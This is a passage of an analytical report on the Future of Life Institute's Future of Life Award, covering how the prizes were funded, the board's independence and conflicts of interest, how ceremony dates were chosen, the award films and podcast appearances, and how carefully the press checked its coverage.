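FLI explains in the notes to its *Financial Statements* for 2025 that it records a restricted gift as unrestricted if it spends the money in the year it arrives. Tallinn could therefore have given money for a prize each year without the gift appearing on the year-end balance sheet. This could have happened in 2023, when FLI received about $625,000 in donations in addition to $4.25 million in investments. Such a gift could not have covered the prizes in 2022 or 2024, because direct donations in those years were smaller than the cost of the prizes.

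FLI may still be right to credit Tallinn with funding the award. He could have given unrestricted money in earlier years on the understanding that some of it would pay for the award, given through a related organisation, or repaid FLI afterwards. An informal arrangement of this kind is the most likely explanation, with FLI paying each bill from its general funds. On its finances page, which includes figures for 2025, FLI writes that Tallinn has donated "in the past". At the end of 2025 it held no restricted funds, so it had no money that a donor had reserved for future prizes.

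Most of FLI's general funds come from a different donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a very large unconditional gift in 2021. FLI uses part of the gift as an endowment. It calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. FLI does not connect his gift with the award, but in 2022 the endowment probably paid for the prizes, at least at first.

### Independence from the funder

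Tallinn helps to govern FLI, and FLI says he also pays for its prize. This could let him influence who wins, or discourage colleagues from proposing people he would dislike. Alfred Nobel, by contrast, funded his prizes through his will, which left the choice of winners to institutions in Sweden and Norway, so he had no say in any particular prize.

On its finances page, FLI describes Tallinn as one of five board members, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy, and adds that "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." The word "other" implies that Tallinn does have influence, though as a director and not because of his gifts. The statement is about FLI's policy positions and does not mention the award, so it doesn't show whether Tallinn helps to choose the winners.

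According to FLI's tax return for 2024, directors and officers filed annual disclosures under the policy, and the whole board reviewed them and identified no conflicts of interest that year. In the same year, FLI honoured Omohundro, who had written a paper with Tegmark. Such policies mostly concern money, so the board may never have considered whether co-authorship was a conflict.

The return also lists only two of the five directors as independent. Independence on Form 990 depends mainly on whether directors or their relatives receive money from the organisation or its affiliates. FLI pays Aguirre, and a related organisation paid Tegmark, who is married to Chita-Tegmark, so the two independent directors are presumably Krakovna and Tallinn. A donor can count as independent however much he gives, because the test is meant to identify people who profit from a charity.

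Tallinn's money probably gives him little influence over the award today. If he withdrew his support over a choice he disagreed with, FLI could replace the $150,000 from its budget of more than $17 million without much trouble. A threat to withdraw would have carried more weight in 2020, when two prizes would have taken a fifth of the year's spending. His board seat, which he would have even if he had never paid for a prize, now gives him more influence than his donations do.

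Relying on a founder also has the advantage that FLI has no outside sponsor to please. It refuses donations from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work). These companies therefore can't fund the prize to secure an award for one of their own scientists.

Nobody outside FLI has to agree with its choices, which is a drawback. This hardly mattered in 2017, since FLI's directors had nothing obvious to gain from honouring a Soviet officer who had died in 1998. It matters more for an award in AI safety, where FLI lobbies and gives grants and its directors have colleagues and views. FLI could address much of the concern by publishing who votes on the award and when a director has to step aside.

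## Ceremonies, films and press coverage

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its first two awards at ceremonies timed to interest reporters, and has since put more effort into films and podcasts. Major newspapers covered the first award. Much of the attention to later awards came from the honorees' own universities, Vox and a science podcast.

### London and Cambridge, 2017

To give the first award, FLI had to track down Arkhipov's relatives in Russia. Iain Ballantyne reported in the naval magazine *Warships International Fleet Review* that FLI held the ceremony in London partly because the family could get there more easily than to Boston, where FLI was based.

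The ceremony took place on 27 October 2017 at the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Tegmark told the audience what Arkhipov had done during the missile crisis, then presented the award to Arkhipov's daughter, Elena Andriukova, and his grandson Sergei. According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Elena said the family was grateful and that her father "did his part for the future".

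Two days later, Elena and Sergei appeared on stage in Cambridge with Tegmark and the three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price, and Tallinn, who also co-founded FLI. The centre's notice of the event, *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award* (2017), describes the submarine incident in nearly the same words as FLI's announcement, including the doubtful "single-handedly".

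### New York, 2018

FLI honoured Petrov on 26 September 2018 at the Museum of Mathematics in New York. His daughter Elena accepted the award, accompanied by her husband Victor. The mathematician Hannah Fry, who had just written a book about algorithms, pointed out that it is sometimes crucial to keep a human involved as machines take over more decisions. Steven Mao, executive producer of the Petrov documentary *The Man Who Saved the World*, also attended. The film was about to go on sale online, so the ceremony was useful publicity for it.

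Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, said that Petrov deserved "humanity's profound gratitude", but it is unclear whether he attended the ceremony. Tegmark (2018) wrote in *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* that Ban said this at the ceremony. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quotes the words without giving a location, and its caption to the group photograph does not list him. He may have sent a written statement.

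Petrov's son Dmitry could not attend, and the Future of Life Institute has given two versions of the reason. The headline of Tegmark's (2018) original announcement, *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*, ended "but US denies visa", though Tegmark wrote below it that Dmitry had missed his flight because the US embassy delayed his visa. In its annual report the following February, the institute wrote that the United States had "declined to approve" the application.

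The account of a visa delay is better supported than that of a refusal, because Tegmark tied the delay to a specific event, the missed flight, while neither mention of a refusal includes any detail. A pending application can also feel like a refusal to somebody who needs a visa that week. In his speech, Tegmark called the episode emblematic of the frosty relations that made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

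### Choosing the date

Nearly every award has come on or near a relevant anniversary. For 2020 and 2021, the table uses the date of the first film about the award on the Future of Life Institute's main award page.

| Award | Date | Occasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 27 October, London | 55th anniversary of Arkhipov's decision |
| 2018 | 26 September, New York | 35th anniversary of Petrov's decision |
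| 2019 | 9 April | Eve of the 47th anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2020 | 8 December, online | Eve of the 41st anniversary of experts certifying the end of smallpox |
| 2021 | 16 September, online | The UN's ozone day |
| 2022 | 6 August, New York | 77th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, during the nuclear treaty review |
| 2023 | 13 November, Los Angeles | A week before the 40th anniversary of *The Day After* |
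| 2024 | 8 December, San Francisco | None obvious |

A prize for something that happened decades ago has little news value, but an anniversary gives editors a reason to run the story on a particular day. FLI openly tied Petrov's award to an anniversary, announcing it as a celebration that "today is not the 35th anniversary of World War III", a line Tegmark had already used about Arkhipov.

FLI released *How We Saved the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 2021, the UN's ozone day, which marks the signing of the Montreal Protocol on that date in 1987. In 2020 the pandemic probably mattered more than the smallpox anniversary, since FLI called its first smallpox film *How to defeat a virus much deadlier than COVID*.

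FLI held its 2022 award ceremony on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, while governments were in New York to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to UCLA's *Future of Life Institute honors Richard Turco and other ‘nuclear winter’ pioneers*. Jones (2022), in *FLI August 2022 Newsletter*, wrote that FLI hoped the award would refocus attention on nuclear war, and quoted Tegmark's complaint that discussion of that year's geopolitical conflict was "absurdly cavalier" about the risk.

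The 2022 award also came with more discussion than the earlier ones. Consortium News' *Is Nuclear Winter Coming?* (2022), published two days before the ceremony, lists two panels. Javorsky was to moderate Robock, Toon and Turco in a panel on the science. Tegmark was to chair the other, with Birks, Stenchikov and Ann Druyan, Sagan's widow and co-writer on *Cosmos*, on how the scientists had communicated their findings. Each honoree received a plaque as well as the money, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AOS Alum Alan Robock Receives the 2022 Future of Life Award* (2022).

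The 2024 ceremony was private, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced it only the next day. In the headline of its press release, FLI linked the award to the speed of AI progress rather than to an anniversary. Moor had died, and FLI did not say in the release who accepted the award for him.

### Films and podcasts

FLI's main award page lists seven films about the award, released between April 2019 and November 2023. FLI also made a video for the 2024 award. It had good reason to think that films would reach a large audience, because *Slaughterbots*, its 2017 film about small autonomous weapons, had about 70 million views by early 2019, by FLI's own estimate. Films also let FLI tell the story in its own way, without relying on newspapers to print it.

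FLI's account of nuclear winter has spread beyond its own films. FLI released *These 8 People May Have Saved Your Life* in July 2022 and *The Story of Nuclear Winter* on the day of the ceremony. Nine days later, the news site ScheerPost posted the second film with a text credited to the Future of Life Institute (2022). KAUST, Stenchikov's university, wrote in *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) that nuclear winter had helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war could not be won, and cited FLI's YouTube film as its source.

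The Future of Life Institute says in *Future Of Life Award 2023* (2023) that it produced the 2023 film about *The Day After* and *WarGames*. The main award page does not give view counts for any of the films.

FLI's own podcasts had 83,000 listens in 2018 across 20 new episodes, or roughly 4,000 an episode. FLI could also reach audiences through other people's podcasts. In 2023 the honorees Lasker, Parkes and Meyer appeared on StarTalk, hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Their episode, *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* (2023), came out on 14 November, the day after FLI's press release. Lasker said that his parents had been friends of the Reagans, and that a chance meeting with Nancy Reagan led to a screening of *WarGames* at Camp David.

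Tyson gave the award a generous introduction but did not question whether the films had reduced the risk of war. One guest described the two Russian honorees as men who had refused an order to launch, but Petrov never received one. The episode carried ordinary advertisements, and StarTalk did not credit FLI as a sponsor in its notes.

StarTalk released *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro* on 13 December 2024, five days after the San Francisco event, and thanked "our friends at Future of Life Institute for supporting today's episode". This is the usual way to acknowledge a sponsor, so FLI almost certainly paid for some of the episode, though StarTalk did not give an amount. On its award page, FLI says that the winners appeared on the podcast but doesn't mention its support.

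Although the conversation was sponsored, Tyson challenged Friedman about her field, asking why inventors should have to build ethics into their designs when society could teach people to use inventions well. She replied that discovering basic knowledge is different from building tools for people to use, and that engineers are always choosing what to work on anyway. Tyson did not question the award itself, and told her at the end that her answer was a reminder of why she had won.

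### What reporters checked

The first award received the most prominent coverage. *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) listed articles in The Times, The Guardian, The Independent and The Atlantic. The first three credited Arkhipov in their headlines with preventing nuclear war. The Atlantic's headline, "When the World Lucked Out of a Nuclear War", emphasized luck more, and its article linked the anniversary to the crisis over North Korea.

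The Independent's article shows how little checking a story like this could get. Farand (2017) wrote the article, *Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov who prevented nuclear war 50 years ago honoured*, before the ceremony. She added details that were not in FLI's announcement, such as the names of American ships, and wrote that a launch needed the consent of three officers. She did not quote a historian or mention that the accounts conflict, although Drent had warned 14 years earlier how much the story depended on one man's memories. The only outside expert she quoted was Fihn, whose comments came from The Times and whose campaign had worked with FLI on the nuclear ban treaty.

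Ballantyne was a little more careful, writing that FLI had "credited" Arkhipov with saving the world and that Arkhipov had "arguably" done so. He added that Arkhipov had survived a reactor accident on another submarine the year before. But he used the same quotations from Tegmark and Tallinn as FLI's announcement, and presented Arkhipov's formal refusal as established fact.

FLI listed five outlets as covering Petrov's award in 2018: the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Vox, the Daily Mail, the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star and the trade site Engineering 360. Tegmark wrote the Bulletin's article, which an editor's note describes as a version of a piece that FLI had already published, so it should not count as independent coverage. The Daily Star ran its piece in the opinion section.

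One reader raised a good objection in the comments on Tegmark's article, asking why Petrov got all the attention when a Canadian officer at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, had correctly doubted an earlier false alarm. Another reader replied that the Canadian had backup systems to consult and Petrov did not, but the first reader disputed this.

Some reporters gave Petrov a larger role than FLI had. FLI wrote in its announcement that he "helped avert" a war, while Vox wrote in its headline that "one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems, preserves a press report in Spanish that repeats FLI's joke about the anniversary of World War III. The report also claims that Petrov decided not to retaliate, but he had no authority to make that decision. Korducki's article, which included Podvig's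 doubts, was published seven years after the award.

### Coverage after 2018

For the 2019 award, the Future of Life Institute's nomination page lists coverage only from Vox, which also covered the 2021 award. The honorees' universities and employers also published notices, but they had an interest in celebrating their staff and graduates and little reason to question the institute's account.

In 2023 FLI pointed to articles by CNN and the Los Angeles Times, both much larger outlets. The Los Angeles Times headline was "The three filmmakers who saved the world", although FLI had honoured five people. FLI presents the articles as marking the films' 40th anniversary, so editors might well have run them without the award. Choosing an anniversary makes coverage more likely, but also makes it harder to tell how much of the coverage the award caused.

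According to a 2019 press release on Meselson's award, posted by Harvard's Belfer Center, the aim was to establish a "meme" that future generations eventually reward people who do them a great favour. For that to happen, the idea has to spread well beyond people who already follow FLI. National newspapers covered the first award in 2017, but their articles don't show how many readers noticed the prize or remembered it. Six years later, Parkes joked on StarTalk that it was "the most prestigious award that no one has ever heard of", which suggests he thought it was still little known.

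The honorees' stories seem to be remembered longer than the award's name. The headline of Vox's article on Petrov originally began "35 years ago today", according to FLI's September 2018 newsletter. Vox later changed it to *36 years ago today, one man saved us from world-ending nuclear war* (Matthews, 2018), so it evidently thought the story worth promoting again in 2019, a year after Petrov's award.
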